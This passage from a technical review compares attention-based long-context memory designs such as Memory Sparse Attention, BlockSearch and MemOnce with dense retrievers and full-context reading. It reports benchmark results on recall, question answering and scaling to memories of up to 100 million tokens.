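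The advantage also didn't carry over to OBLIQ, a benchmark in which the right passages are only indirectly related to the query. In one task, the query is a competition maths problem and the right passages are other problems that call for similar reasoning. Each query has around ten right passages. The dense retriever put 5.7% of them in its top five, and the best attention model 2.9%. When the task was to find prose passages with similar arguments, the figures were 2.5% and 0.6%. In a third task, finding tweets that match a description, both scored below 0.5%. Attention seems to generalise better when a question shares words with the right document, but these results are no reason to expect an advantage on other unfamiliar tasks.

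### Memory Sparse Attention and 100 million tokens

Chen and colleagues report that the answers from Memory Sparse Attention (MSA) get less than 9% worse as its memory grows from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. They built MSA from Qwen3-4B, a model about seven times the size of BlockSearch.

MSA also processes each document separately. In the upper half of its layers, it then averages the keys and the values over every 64 tokens, so a 640-token document takes up 10 slots per layer. Each slot also has a second key, used only for routing. The model compares a routing query for each question token with all the routing keys and averages the results over the attention heads. A document's score is the best match between any question token and any of its slots. The model attends to the 16 documents with the highest scores.

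The model first uses these compressed slots to write the identifiers of the documents it considers relevant, and the system adds their original text to the question. The model can then search again with this text in view, repeating the cycle until it has enough to answer. On four sets of questions, removing the original text lowered the average answer score from 3.69 to 2.33 out of 5. The compressed memory therefore serves mainly as an index, and the model reads the chosen documents much as a retrieval-augmented model does.

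Chen and colleagues trained the model on 159 billion tokens of retrieval examples, with an extra loss that raised the routing scores of the right documents. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions from memories of 8,000 tokens and later 64,000. For the scaling test, a language model graded its answers to MS MARCO questions from 0 to 5. The average score was 4.02 with 16,000 tokens of memory and 3.67 with 100 million, about 1,500 times the largest memory in training. The original Qwen3-4B, which attends to everything, had fallen below 1.5 by 512,000 tokens.

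MSA looked weaker when Gollapudi and colleagues ran it on their own corpora. Its recall@1 on MS MARCO fell from 93.8% with 500 documents to 16.0% with 10,000 documents (about 950,000 tokens). On Natural Questions, its recall@1 was only 59.7% even with 500 documents, compared with 95.5% for the dense retriever.

The two tests define success differently. Recall@1 counts only cases where the labelled document comes first. A grader rewards a good answer whichever passage it came from, and gives 1 point even to an answer with the wrong facts if it addresses the question. MSA can also retrieve several documents and search more than once before it answers, while recall@1 allows a single guess.

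The documents differ too. Chen and colleagues describe their test as adding a large amount of irrelevant text, most of which a router can reject easily. In the harder test, the largest corpus includes 24 distractors for every question, which a strong retriever picked for their similarity to that question. A memory can therefore be easier to search even if it is a hundred times as large.

The dense retriever also fell to 20.2% in the harder test, so MSA's drop to 16.0% isn't a collapse like BlockSearch's. MSA's routing still works in a memory of a million tokens, but it has no advantage over a dense retriever paired with a much smaller model.

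Chen and colleagues also compared MSA with ordinary retrieval pipelines that used Qwen3-4B to write the answers. Over nine question sets, with memories of 277,000 to 10 million tokens, MSA averaged 3.76 and the best pipeline averaged 3.37. MSA's largest lead was on MS MARCO, where it scored 4.14 against 3.03. Most of that lead came from the second stage of fine-tuning, since MSA scored 3.20 before it. The pipelines used published models that hadn't had this fine-tuning, so the comparison probably overstates what the architecture contributes.

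### Answering from the full context or from retrieved passages

Nie and colleagues tested question answering, which takes more than naming the right document. They gave the same model, Qwen3.5-4B, either the whole memory or eight pieces of it chosen by MiniLM, a small text encoder. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for their own design, MemOnce, which looks up stored states and expands them into a KV cache.

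| Question set | Memory (tokens) | Full context | Retrieved pieces | MemOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemBench | 4,000 | 82.6 | 70.7 | 84.3 |
| LoCoMo | 21,000 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 67.0 |
| LongMemEval | 115,000 | 42.2 | 52.4 | 47.4 |
| PersonaMem-128 | 128,000 | 43.5 | 51.0 | 53.6 |
| PersonaMem-1M | 1 million | 33.6 | 45.2 | 48.0 |
| HotpotQA, merged passages | 1.35 million | 26.6 | 52.2 | 59.4 |

The full context scores higher on the two short memories, and retrieval scores higher on the four long ones. PersonaMem's questions have four options each, so the full-context score of 33.6% at a million tokens is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Each row uses different questions, so the table can't show the exact length at which retrieval becomes better. Qwen3.5-4B has full attention in only 8 of its 32 layers and a form of linear attention in the rest, so a model with full attention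 throughout might do better on the long memories.

Other comparisons favour the full context, mostly with shorter texts and questions that combine several facts. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested five open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Each model answered the same questions with no text, only the passages it needed, the full context, and retrieved passages. The score with no text measures what the model already knew, so gains above it can be attributed to the text. If a model scores 0.2 with no text, 0.8 with only the needed passages and 0.5 with the full context, the full context gave it half of the possible gain.

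On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts, models did better with the full context than with retrieved passages. Better retrieval narrowed some of the gaps but did not reverse the result. In synthetic tests, though, the models achieved less of the possible gain when the evidence was inside a long input than when they received it in compact form.

Lookup struggles with questions that depend on several passages because it has to return all of them. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested search over 609 news articles, using questions that each needed two to four facts. The search found at least one of the needed facts far more reliably than it found all of them. Splitting documents into chunks also discards information that a question may rely on. For example, a question may ask about a result in "Smith et al.",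 but a paragraph from the middle of that paper usually doesn't say who wrote it.

Banerjee and colleagues tested ten proprietary and three open-weight models, but their setup favours the full context. Each model given the full context received all the right articles plus 20 others, about 60,000 tokens, while the retriever had to search all 1.2 million tokens. They say this measures how much retrieval failures contribute to errors and isn't a direct contest. The news test also used only 50 questions.

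Retrieval does worst when the evidence is spread over a whole collection. In *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers depend on evidence scattered across up to thousands of documents, retrieval with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.9% at 128,000 tokens and 17.4% at 1 million. A memory agent, which keeps its own record of what it has read, scored 67.6% and 45.0% with the same model. Retrieval nearly failed at 4 million tokens and above, and 10 million tokens no longer fit in the model's context.

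Both methods can be perfect when each question needs one distinctive fact. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) put structured facts in a model's context and got every answer right with up to 7,200 of them. By 7,400 facts, the context window had overflowed and accuracy was zero. Looking up the five closest facts and passing them to Claude Sonnet gave 100% accuracy at every size up to 10,000 facts. Attention showed no sign of dilution before the window overflowed, probably because the facts were so easy to tell apart.

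Training also matters. *LongR* (2026) trained a model to refer back to evidence in its context while reasoning. On LongBench v2, a set of hard questions about long documents, the model beat both systems that search once and systems that search repeatedly. Both kinds of system searched with the question and the answer options, which may not resemble the passages that connect one piece of evidence to another.

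### Memories larger than those in training

A dense retriever computes each document's vector and score independently of the others, so growing its store from 256 to 10,000 documents doesn't change the calculation for each one, though it gives more chances for a wrong document to score higher than the right one. An attention layer combines all the documents in one read, and every later layer depends on the result. If training never included so many wrong documents, the later layers receive inputs unlike any they have learned to handle.

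The attention models that held up best as memory grew all used a lookup to limit the softmax to a fixed number of slots. BlockSearch with routing attends to 256 documents from layer 17 onwards, and MSA attends to 16. MemOnce attends to 64 chunks and a short window of recent text. Nie and colleagues trained it on conversations that averaged 7,100 tokens and never exceeded 64,000, yet it beat the full-context model on all four of the long memories in their tests. When they turned off its lookup, its average over the first five question sets fell from 60.1% to 36.8%. It scored 59.7% with 16 chunks and 58.9% with 128, so attending to more of the memory didn't help.

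This fits with older results. Sparse Access Memory still worked on sequences 20 times as long as those it was trained on, and Memorizing Transformers did better after brief extra training with the larger memory.

Gemini 3 Flash, a long-context model, came close to a dense retriever at nearly a million tokens without being trained for the task. Its developers presumably trained it on much longer contexts than BlockSearch saw, which suggests that BlockSearch collapsed partly because its training contexts were short. The researchers could use Gemini only through its public interface, so they couldn't check whether its attention also selects part of the memory before reading it.

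The only matched comparison of attention and a dense retriever uses small base models, with 0.6 billion and 0.36 billion parameters, and one sample of 400 questions for each collection. BlockSearch was trained on only 256 documents at a time, so it is unclear how much of the gap longer training would close.

BlockSearch also learned only to write codes. After this training, Qwen3-0.6B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 40.2% to 33.6%. Gollapudi and colleagues expect that mixing ordinary text into the training would prevent this drop, but they haven't tested a model that both finds the document and answers the question.
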